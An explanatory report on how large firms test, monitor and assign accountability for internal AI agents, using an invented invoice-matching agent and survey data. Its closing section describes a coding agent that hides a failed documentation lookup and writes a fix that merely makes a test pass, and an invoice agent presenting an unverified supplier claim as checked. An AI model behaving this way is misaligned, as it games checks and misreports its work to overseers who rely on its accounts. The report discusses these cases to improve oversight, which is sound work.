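# How large firms evaluate their internal AI agents and decide who answers for the results

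## What an internal AI agent is and where people check its work

An internal AI agent is a software system that carries out multi-step work with a firm's tools and data, mainly for the firm's employees. Large firms use them to match invoices, sort reports of computer faults, write code and search company records. Each agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text, including commands to other software. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the agent. It often buys access to the model from another company, the *vendor*.

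The agent works in a cycle. Its model receives an instruction and a list of available tools, issues a command (a search of the purchasing database, for instance), and uses the result to produce the next command. The cycle ends when the task is complete, or when it reaches a limit or a person stops it. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), gave respondents a similar definition, that an agent plans its own series of steps and carries them out without a person directing each one.

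A chatbot answers a question and leaves any action to the person who asked, while an agent also calls other systems, changes settings and works through the rest of the task (Help Net Security, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 2026).

A fixed script also acts, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. Firms often buy such scripts as "robotic process automation". If a supplier moves the invoice number to a different corner of the page, the script stops with an error or copies whatever is now in the old place. An agent will probably find the number in its new position, but it may also pick up a delivery number by mistake and carry on. Its behaviour comes from a trained model, so there are no written steps that people can read beforehand to see when this will happen. They therefore have to judge an agent mostly by what it does over many cases.

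Agents that serve customers use the same technology as internal agents, but their mistakes immediately reach people outside the firm. An employee can often catch an internal agent's error before it does damage. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers gave this as one reason for starting with internal uses. The distinction is blurry, since an internal agent may still write to suppliers or change records that customers depend on.

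### One invoice, from arrival to payment

In an invented example, a manufacturer runs an agent that handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order, drafts a memo on whether to approve it, and is allowed to write to suppliers for missing papers. It cannot release a payment without a person's sign-off.

An invoice arrives for 400 pump seals at £46 each, £18,400 in all. The agent reads the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amounts, and finds a purchase order for 400 seals at the same price. It looks up the delivery record, where the warehouse has entered only 360. The missing 40 seals are worth £1,840. The agent emails the supplier for proof of delivery and receives a note showing that the other 40 went to a second site. It drafts a memo that lists the documents, explains the gap and recommends payment in full.

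A clerk in the accounts department compares the memo with the papers. This is *review*, which means examining work to find errors. Once satisfied, the clerk gives *sign-off* by recording an approval, an authorised person's decision that the work may take effect. The firm moves the money only after that. Here the clerk does both jobs, but a firm can give them to different people.

The payment system rejects any payment that lacks an employee's recorded approval, so the agent cannot release one on its own. This is a stronger barrier than an instruction telling the agent not to pay. Help Net Security makes the same argument for allow-lists, which are short written lists of the systems and data an agent may use and the actions it may take. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so it holds even when the agent misbehaves.

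People judge the invoice agent at four points:

- Before release, the finance team runs the agent on old invoices for which experienced clerks have agreed the right answer, and compares the results.
- Once the agent is in use, the team measures its performance across the whole flow of invoices: how many memos the clerks correct, how many duplicate payments turn up later, how often the agent asks a supplier for a paper the firm already holds.
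- A *reviewer*, such as the clerk with the pump seals, examines single items.
- Every so often somebody decides whether to widen the agent's authority, leave it alone or withdraw it. That decision falls to the agent's *owner*, the named employee who answers for its purpose, limits and results.

None of these can replace the others. The clerk may get the £18,400 right and still learn nothing about the other 9,999 invoices that month. Even an error rate of 1% means 100 wrong memos, and the rate doesn't show which ones they are.

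Widening an agent's authority is the decision that firms most easily let happen gradually, without anyone making it. *CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating agents in large organisations, sets out five levels of authority. An agent at Level 0 runs only in a sandbox, a closed test environment without live data. At Level 1 it may retrieve and summarise approved information, and at Level 2 it may prepare actions that a person must approve. Level 3 allows limited actions within set boundaries. Level 4 allows whole workflows, provided the firm monitors the agent continuously, can replay what it did and reviews it periodically. The proposal advises most firms to begin at Levels 1 and 2, and to require a formal evaluation before any high-risk agent moves above Level 2. For payments, the invoice agent is at Level 2. If its owner let it pay bills under £200 unaided, it would move to Level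 3, and the owner would need evidence for that step from the tests, the monthly measurements and the clerks' corrections.

### In the loop, on the loop, and reviewing totals

Practitioners distinguish levels of human involvement. A person *in the loop* approves each action before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* lets the agent act, watches it, and intervenes to stop or correct it. At the lowest level of involvement, people set the agent's goals and limits, then review only totals, checking individual cases when something in the totals seems wrong.

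The invoice agent works under two of these at once. A clerk is in the loop for payments. An employee is on the loop for emails to suppliers, which go out immediately while the employee watches a running list and can stop them. The firm would be reviewing totals if it let the agent pay small bills by itself and a manager checked the total paid and the numbers of disputes and refunds each month.

*Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) argues that firms should choose among five levels of autonomy rather than simply allow or forbid an agent: observe, draft, prepare for approval, execute low-risk or reversible actions, and execute high-impact work. The invoice agent observes when it looks up a delivery record, prepares when it drafts a payment for sign-off, and executes a low-risk action when it emails a supplier. Because one agent can work at several levels, a firm can usefully assess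 its autonomy only by considering each kind of action separately.

An agent may also have more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that this is the case when people approve its work as a formality. This can happen when reviewers have too little time. At the invented firm, checking 10,000 invoices a month at three minutes each would take 500 hours, the work of more than three full-time clerks. A single clerk with 150 hours a month would have 54 seconds for each invoice. The paper therefore calls for evidence to support any claim that a person is in the loop, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and how good a sample of their reviews is. For agents that act first and hand over to a person when they run into difficulty, the paper recommends measuring how quickly the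 person responds and takes competent control, and what the agent does during the delay.

Some firms doubt that people can keep approving each action an agent takes. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that the rise of agents had challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. This makes sense where volumes are high, but firms then have to show that their monitoring works, and monitoring is useful only to the extent that someone can intervene. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agent products, found six, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, whose agents can start work when an email arrives or a database changes and carry out the task with no person involved. Twenty of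 the 30 products document a way to pause or stop an agent, but on some enterprise platforms the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. On such a platform, a clerk who spots one bad email to a supplier would have to halt the whole invoice run to prevent another.

### How widely large firms use agents

Government surveys have the best samples, but most ask about AI in general. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of American firms with 250 or more employees use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports rates of 50% to 60% for very large firms in information, professional services and finance. It also found that among firms of all sizes that use AI, 66% use it only to augment people's tasks. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 49% of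 firms with 250 or more employees used AI in June 2026, but only 9% of those users described their use as extensive.

None of those figures covers agents alone. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) comes closer, but its category "virtual agents or chat bots" combines the two. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* counts agents separately and found that 7% of businesses using AI had them. Since 16% of businesses use AI, that is about 1% of all businesses. The sample includes very small firms, so the figure is a poor guide to large ones.

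For large firms, the most useful number comes from McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The figures are self-reported, and an organisation counts even if it is scaling agents in only one function. But the definition of agents excludes chatbots, and the contrast between large and small firms is consistent with official figures for AI as a whole.

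Counting the agents is less informative, because the count doesn't show what any of them may do. The Bank of England's chief technology officer has said that the bank has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees, or roughly one for every three, and expects to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*.

### How much the agents may do alone

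The best evidence on autonomy comes from a survey of UK finance that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the conduct regulator, published in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. The results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments. On this evidence, agents that handle payments in British finance ordinarily prepare them and wait for a clerk.

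Commercial surveys describe firms that give agents more authority. For *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), EY, which sells consulting and assurance, surveyed 1,754 senior leaders across 17 sectors and 25 countries, all at organisations that already use agents. It found that 83% use agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as document search, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. The choice of sample must explain part of the difference from the UK figures.

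The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Depending on which of five categories of AI they were asked about, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports the results alongside comment from Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI services. One of the five categories is robotic process automation, which includes simple scripts that copy figures between two systems and have seldom needed approval. The survey therefore cannot show that more than half of large firms have unsupervised agents. The regulators' survey is the better guide to how much authority firms have handed over, at least in finance, because it separates recommending from executing.

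Two further surveys seem to contradict each other on whether human checks are increasing, though both can be true. KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) reports that 63% of organisations now require people to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier. KPMG advises firms on AI governance, so it benefits from growing demand for controls. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, covered by Help Net Security with comment from the security vendor Illumio, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year before. For example, a firm may adopt a general rule that people validate outputs and in the same year stop requiring approval for particular steps. The invoice firm would do this if it kept sign-off for payments but let the emails go out unread.

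Respondents to the security survey may also not know the answer for their own firms. Of the 1,100 surveyed, 84% said they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

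## Testing an agent against expert judgement before release

Before the invented manufacturer lets its agent handle live invoices, the finance team has to decide whether the agent's memos are good enough. A simple program can check that the purchase order exists, that the quantities and prices multiply out to the total, and that the firm has not already paid the same invoice number. But someone who knows the work has to judge whether a delivery note from a second site is adequate proof that 40 missing pump seals arrived, or whether the memo gives a clerk enough information to approve £18,400, because no fixed rule settles either question.

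Software development agents are easier to evaluate, because a programmer can run the code an agent writes against a suite of tests and get results within minutes. Pan and colleagues found in their interviews that most other agents lack such quick feedback. The developers of one AI agent used in insurance learned of its mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

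Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, don't test an agent against a firm's own rules. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews three benchmarks of office work. The tasks in all three don't depend on any company's general policies, processes or strategy, so none could include the manufacturer's rule on which of its sites may sign for goods. A firm that wants to test an agent against its own rules therefore needs a *reference set*, which is a set of tasks with answers agreed by experts, and a *rubric*, the written criteria by which graders score an output.

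### How teams tested agents in 2025

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues studied teams that build agents. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full use and 6 with pilots. They also ran an online survey, received 306 valid responses, and kept the 86 that concerned agents in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 of those 86 respondents answered the one on evaluation methods.

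Of those 31 respondents, 74% said people check the agent's outputs for correctness. Automated graders, which are language models that score another model's output, came second at 52%, and fixed rules came third at 42%. Respondents could choose more than one method, and 39% combined an automated grader with human checking.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give some users a new version while others keep the old one. Of the other five teams, one wrote its set from scratch with answers from experts, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Most teams had no set partly because building one takes so much work. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to draw on and spent months collecting and labelling cases.

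These percentages come from a small and unusual sample. The 74% is 23 of 31 respondents, and even if those 31 had been picked at random, the true share could lie anywhere from about 57% to 86%. In fact, the researchers began with teams in their own professional network and publicised the survey through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. People who follow agent conferences and already have an agent in use are probably more practised than most, so weak teams are unlikely to explain the lack of benchmark sets. The researchers present the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each method is.

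A slightly later survey had similar results. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) questioned 27 of the 50 AI product companies they had invited through a startup accelerator, in December 2025 and January 2026. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria. Nine relied on inspecting a small set of sample cases by hand, and only three had a structured test set with automated scoring. Nineteen left testing to developers as a side task. Seventeen (63%) reported low confidence that a new version was better after they changed the model or its instructions.

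These are young companies that sell AI, so the figures are weak evidence about testing departments at large banks or manufacturers. They still matter to large firms that buy AI, because most of the 27 sell to other businesses and a buyer cannot assume that its supplier has tested the product well.

### Choosing the cases

Lu and colleagues also set out a method for turning a company's needs into tests, which a deployer could copy. They worked with seven companies and produced 94 tasks in six fields, including recruitment, procurement and clinical research. The work had four stages:

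1. They chose companies with real tasks to offer and experts willing to help write the criteria.
2. They spent about a month with each company, meeting at least weekly, to find out what the work consisted of and which part of it they could test.
3. They put each task into a standard package containing the request, the input files, the scoring method and, where one existed, a reference answer.
4. They ran agents on the tasks and corrected the tasks and scoring together with the company, usually over three or four rounds.

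The second stage changed the tests most. One clinical data company first said it needed to convert Word documents into a structured data format. The meetings showed that its staff had to work out which phase of a trial a passage referred to, extract the rules that triggered each step, match them to fields on a form, and check the result against several constraints. An agent could have passed a file-conversion test without doing any of that. The researchers also left the requests as vague as they had found them, because working out what a request means is part of the job.

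Where possible, the correct answers were decisions the companies had actually made. In one recruitment task, the agent picks six of 24 applicants and is scored on how many of them the company chose to interview. This is better than asking a model to invent an ideal shortlist, but past decisions can be arbitrary. No agent scored above 39 out of 100 in recruitment, while the best reached 88 in procurement. Part of that gap may come from the answers rather than the agents, because a second recruiter might not have chosen the same six people, whereas a computer can check which valid combination of parts is cheapest.

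The manufacturer's finance team collects 600 old invoices, all of them old enough for later events, such as a refund or a dispute, to have shown whether the firm paid correctly. Two experienced clerks separately work out the right answer for each one, then compare their answers with each other and with what the firm did. The team divides the invoices into three groups:

- 200 for building the agent and training the graders.
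- 300 drawn at random from the past year, which the developers do not see before the release test.
- 100 chosen because they are rare or costly to get wrong: 20 each of changed bank details, duplicates under a new invoice number, short deliveries, missing purchase orders and credit notes.

The random group represents an ordinary year, but it may leave out the invoices that matter most. If one invoice in 500 arrives with changed bank details, a random sample of 300 will more likely than not contain none. The team reports the two results separately because their average would not show how the agent would perform in any real month. It also withholds the 300 invoices from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the agent until it got those particular invoices right.

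Published failures are a good source of difficult cases. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models on 150 tasks at a simulated online retailer, written by people with customer support experience. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs". The database spelled the brand as one word, so searching for the two-word name returned nothing, and three models reported that the shop did not stock the cards. Supplier names vary in the same way, so the finance team should include examples in its test cases. It should also include invoices that no one can properly approve. When Lu and colleagues set procurement problems with no valid solution, most responses made one up instead of reporting that the requirements conflicted.

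### Writing the rubric

For the memo about the pump seals, the rubric might contain five criteria:

- The memo names the correct supplier, purchase order and amount.
- It reports that the warehouse recorded 360 seals out of 400.
- It cites the document that shows where the other 40 went.
- Its recommendation follows the firm's payment rules.
- A clerk can check it without hunting for papers that it leaves out.

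The team treats a failure on the first or fourth criterion as a serious error, because it could lead to a wrong payment. A clerk can correct a failure on any of the other criteria in a minute or two. Without this distinction, a clumsy explanation would count as much as paying the wrong supplier.

Criteria are harder to write for things that nobody asked the agent to do. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax benchmark from a company that sells evaluation data, describes a woman who wants to know whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly concluded that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters a great deal if the sale falls through. The answer would have earned full marks under a rubric that covered only her question. An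 experienced tax adviser would have added the deadline, so the rubric needs to come from people with that experience. Much of what they know is unwritten and takes time to draw out.

Several companies in AlphaEval raised their standards during the project as agents improved. A firm should therefore record which version of the rubric it used for each result, or it may mistake stricter grading for a worse agent.

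### Grading blind, and comparing with professionals

The best-known published example of expert grading is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI recruited people to write and judge the tasks. The writers had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz after training. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and the average task takes a professional seven hours.

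The researchers graded outputs from a public subset of 220 tasks. An expert in the task's occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more pieces of work, ranked the work without knowing which came from a person and which from a model, and wrote down the reasons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For every model, the researchers collected three outputs per task and gave each output to three graders, which made nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in all. At an hour per comparison, testing one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time.

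The blinding was imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not edit the writing, so graders could have guessed a file's origin from its style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

An invoice memo is short and follows a template, so the manufacturer can do this in less time and hide the source better. It puts the agent's memos and some past memos by clerks into the same format and shuffles them. The graders come from the accounts department but did not write any of the memos or help build the agent. Each grades alone so that colleagues' verdicts don't influence theirs. If two graders each spend ten minutes on every memo, grading the agent's 400 test memos takes about 133 hours in total.

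Comparing an agent's work with that of professionals shows whether it is as good as what the firm gets now, but not whether it is safe to act on. A grader may prefer the agent's memo for its clear layout even when both memos recommend paying a duplicate invoice. The manufacturer needs the rubric to catch that error and the comparison to find out whether its clerks would have done any better. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% of teams had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

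Scores on GDPval have risen quickly. In the original paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out.

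The testing firm Artificial Analysis has scored newer models on an adapted version of the public tasks, using an automated grader. It reports Elo ratings, which turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into a single number for each model. In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each figure has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the order of those three models could easily be different.

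A score of 84.9% on GDPval does not predict what share of the manufacturer's invoices an agent would get right. GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, and the invoice agent's work involves all three. Each GDPval task also comes with a precise request and everything needed to carry it out. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how graders made their choices, including whether they judged as a paying customer would or went by appearances.

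Models do much worse when the material is untidy and the scoring is strict. AA-Briefcase, a test from June 2026, gives them projects that would last several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The best model met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported in November that the best model scored 12% on another benchmark, built around difficult and valuable fields such as chip design and law. A firm cannot work out its own error rate from any of these numbers.

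Public results are more useful as a warning that a newer model can do worse on some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on its version of GDPval, although it did better on a test of business workflows. Under the standard Elo formula, graders would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. If a vendor replaces the model behind the invoice agent, the finance team has to rerun its test, even when the new model is better at most things.

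The team also has to test the whole agent, not only the model inside it. Lu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 inside four commercial agent products. It averaged 64 out of 100 in the best product and 53 in the worst.

### Measuring how far graders agree

Two competent graders will sometimes disagree about the same memo. If they do so often, the agent's score depends largely on who happened to grade it. The manufacturer finds out by having two graders mark the agent's memos on the 200 invoices it set aside for training. Suppose they produce these results:

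| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| First grader fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

They agree on 180 memos out of 200, or 90%. This sounds better than it is, because most of the memos are good. Two people who each passed 85% of memos without reading them would also agree most of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

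kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each grader passes 170 memos (85%) and fails 30 (15%). By chance, they would both pass a memo 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time and both fail it 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, so chance agreement is 74.5%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

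In the table, at least one grader failed 40 of the memos, but both graders failed only 20 of those. They agree well about good memos but much less about bad ones, which the test is meant to catch.

In AlphaEval, two experts made 1,000 judgements on separate rubric criteria and agreed on 84.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.691. They agreed less often than the manufacturer's graders, but their kappa was higher. Their figures imply that chance would have produced agreement about half the time, so passes and failures must have been fairly evenly balanced. In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, which would be a kappa of roughly 0.42 if graders chose each side about equally often and there were no ties. GDPval does allow ties, so the conversion is approximate, but it suggests that professionals differ a good deal about which of two substantial pieces of work is better.

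Researchers commonly describe kappa values between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial" agreement, but this label is a convention and doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be. Kappa also falls sharply when failures are very rare. If the manufacturer's graders had both passed 180 memos and disagreed on the other 20, as before, they would still agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be slightly below zero. The test set therefore needs enough bad memos to show whether graders can recognise them.

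Kappa also doesn't show whether one grader is stricter than the other. Suppose that in all 20 disagreements the first grader had passed the memo and the second had failed it. Kappa would hardly change, at 0.62, but the agent's pass rate would be 90% according to the first grader and 80% according to the second. If the firm required 85%, the agent would meet the requirement under the first grader but not the second. One of the two experts in AlphaEval was strict and the other lenient, so a firm should look at each grader's pass rate as well as kappa.

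The finance team gives the 20 disputed memos to a third person who knows the payment rules well and can settle them. Pan and colleagues did something similar when they sorted survey answers by industry. Three people sorted the answers, with an average kappa of 0.636, and a fourth decided the cases on which they could not reach a consensus. Most of the disagreements concerned systems that fitted two categories equally well.

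At the manufacturer, a disagreement often reveals a rule that the firm never wrote down. One clerk might accept a delivery note from the second site, while another insists that the warehouse there must first enter the goods in its own records. The third person decides, and the team adds the decision to the rubric. The graders then mark a fresh batch. If agreement is still poor, the rubric needs more work before anyone uses it to judge the agent.

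### The release threshold and what a clean test leaves open

The team should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results, because people who have spent months on an agent can usually find reasons to accept its score. The manufacturer sets three conditions: no serious error on the 300 random invoices, no serious error on the 100 difficult ones, and at most 5% of the random memos needing any correction.

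Suppose the agent makes no serious errors on 300 randomly chosen invoices. Its true rate of serious errors may still be above zero. If that rate is 1%, the chance of no serious errors in 300 invoices is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the agent would pass this test about one time in 20. Statisticians therefore say that a clean run of 300 rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Lower rates remain quite possible, since an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would have a 22% chance of a clean run.

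At the manufacturer's volume, 1% would be 100 serious errors a month. The agent's actual rate may be far lower, but the test is too small to show it. As a rough rule, when a test finds no serious errors, the highest error rate it cannot rule out is three divided by the number of cases. The team would need about 3,000 invoices without a serious error to bring that limit down to 0.1%, or ten errors a month, and few firms will pay experts to grade that many before release.

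This calculation also assumes that the graders notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate could still be about 2% even when they find no serious errors in 300 invoices. The calculation further assumes that the tests are independent. An agent can give different answers to the same invoice, and 16 of the 27 companies in the survey by Lu and colleagues named unstable output as a problem, so it is worth running each case several times. But running 100 invoices three times is not equivalent to running 300 different invoices, because it tests the agent on only 100 sets of circumstances.

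The upper limit on the error rate is much higher for the rare cases. The agent handled all 20 invoices with changed bank details correctly, but with so few cases, its error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Fraudsters often send such invoices, and the firm may not have many more old examples to test. Until it has more, the firm has good reason to have an employee phone the supplier about every change of bank details, whatever the agent recommends.

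## Measuring an agent's errors once it is in use

The manufacturer's agent passed its test on invoices from the past year, but its work will change after release. A large supplier may redesign its invoices, or a new warehouse may record deliveries differently. The vendor may update the model. Employees also find uses that nobody tested. For example, the purchasing department might start sending the agent contracts and asking whether they allow a price rise.

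A change that people would hardly notice can cause an expensive mistake. When a drinks manufacturer put new holiday labels on its products, its AI system treated the unfamiliar labels as an error signal and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. The story comes from John Bruggeman, head of information security at the IT services firm CBTS, and Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale* relays it from the American broadcaster CNBC. This second-hand account of an unnamed company doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

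### How often tested agents fail

There is little survey evidence on agents' errors in use. *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), by the technology news site VentureBeat, reports a June 2026 survey of 157 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. Half said that, in the previous 12 months, their organisation had released an agent or other feature built on a language model that passed its internal tests and then failed a customer. A quarter said this had happened more than once. The survey counted wrong outputs, broken workflows and other lapses in quality as failures.

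The respondents chose to take part, and 64% of them worked at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees. The 50% is the share of organisations with at least one failure, not the share of agents that fail, and an organisation with 50 agents has many more chances of a failure than one with two. VentureBeat found a rate of 54% among the 57 respondents from organisations with 2,500 or more employees, against 48% at smaller ones, but the groups are too small for that difference to mean much. Because the question was about failures that customers saw, the answers provide little evidence about agents that work only for a firm's own staff.

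VentureBeat repeated the survey in August with a different group of 140 readers and panel members. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 61% of those whose organisations test before release had seen such a failure. The June figure of 50% was a share of all respondents, including the 8% whose organisations run no tests. Excluding them raises it to 54%, and with samples this small, the rise from 54% to 61% could easily be chance.

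In the June survey, about half of organisations (51%) checked only whether a running agent was functioning, for instance whether it responded, how fast and at what cost. Only 23% had automated checks on whether its answers were right. If the invoice agent recommended paying a duplicate, the first kind of monitoring would show only that its memo arrived on time and without an error message.

### Sampling the live work

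Experts cannot spend ten minutes on each of 10,000 memos a month. A common solution is to have an automated grader score every memo against the rubric and send experts the ones that it fails or scores with low confidence. The experts also check a random sample of the memos that passed, to look for errors the grader missed.

At the manufacturer, the grader flags 600 memos in a month, or 6%. The experts check all of them, plus 200 of the 9,400 unflagged ones, which takes about 133 hours at ten minutes a memo. The team shuffles the 800 memos into one queue so that the experts don't know which ones the grader flagged. The experts see each memo before any clerk corrects it, because the team wants to measure the agent's errors rather than the errors that remain after review.

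The grader makes mistakes, so the 6% is not the agent's error rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong memos that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct memos that it passes. The team measures both by running the grader on memos that experts have already marked. Suppose sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.95.

The flagged memos are then a mixture of wrong memos that the grader caught and correct memos that it flagged by mistake:

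flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the invoice agent, the correction gives (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3%. A manager who reported 6% would overstate the error rate by a factor of more than four.

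So about 133 of every 10,000 memos are wrong. The grader flags about 107 of these and passes the other 27 or so. It also flags about 493 correct memos, so more than four in five of its flags are false alarms.

The corrected figure is less precise than it looks. If specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.95, the true error rate would be 2.6%, and if it were 0.94, the rate would be zero. The team cannot estimate specificity that closely with a small reference set. Testing the grader on 300 correct memos leaves a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way, and cutting the margin to half a point would take about 7,300 memos. Sometimes the formula gives a negative error rate. If the result is further below zero than chance would explain, the grader is performing differently on live work than it did in the test.

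The team can avoid most of this difficulty by having experts check all 600 flagged memos, which shows that about 107 are wrong, whatever the grader's specificity. The errors among the unflagged memos are much harder to count. If 27 of the 9,400 unflagged memos are wrong, a random check of 200 finds 0.6 errors on average, and in more than half of all months it finds none. A check that finds none rules out only error rates above about 1.5%, or about 140 missed errors. After such a month, the team can say that at least 107 memos were wrong and probably no more than about 250.

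Combining several months of checks gives the team a larger sample. Over five months, the experts check 1,000 unflagged memos and would expect to find about three errors. This works only if the agent and the grader have stayed the same, so the team records both versions with each result. The team can also sample more of the invoices where a mistake would cost the most, as long as it then weights the results to match the actual mix of invoices. Otherwise the large invoices would count for too much in the error rate.

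The sensitivity figure measures only how well the grader catches the kinds of error in the reference set. The grader may miss a new kind every time, and more data from the old set cannot fix this. Such misses are more likely when the same model writes and grades the memos, because it may misread a delivery note the same way twice. Lu and colleagues warn that automated graders' known reliability problems get worse in production. When the experts find an error that the grader missed, the team should add it to the reference set and measure sensitivity again.

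An automated check can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) is a security blogger's commentary on the report of the same name by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It points out that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (programs that sort content automatically) that it had not noticed earlier. The manufacturer could guard against this by giving its grader a few memos with known mistakes every day, much as firms use planted errors to test human reviewers.

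Some firms let automated results alone decide whether a change to their software goes live. In the August survey, 56% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they already allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. Plumb notes that the August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. Each survey had its own self-selected respondents, so the fall may not reflect firms in general. Caution would still be reasonable, because a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 passes one wrong memo in five. Such a grader can help decide which memos experts should read first, but it is a poor basis for releasing payments when no expert has read the memo.

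### Judging the result and judging the steps

So far the experts have judged only the memo. But an agent can reach a correct result by a method that will fail next time or that the firm does not allow, and the experts can't see this from the memo alone.

The software company Red Hat gives the example of a coding agent asked to fix a failing test. The agent tries to look up the documentation and gets an error because the page is missing. It doesn't report the error, and writes a plausible fix from what its model learned in training. The test now passes, but the fix has only hidden the symptom. Someone who checked only the result would approve it, but the agent's *trace*, the record of its commands and what came back, would show that it never read the documentation.

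The invoice agent could do the same with the pump seals. Its memo correctly recommends paying £18,400 and states that the other 40 seals went to a second site. But the trace might show that the agent never opened the delivery note and took the claim about the second site from the supplier's covering email. The firm loses nothing on this invoice, but a supplier who sends a false email next month will get paid for goods that never arrived.

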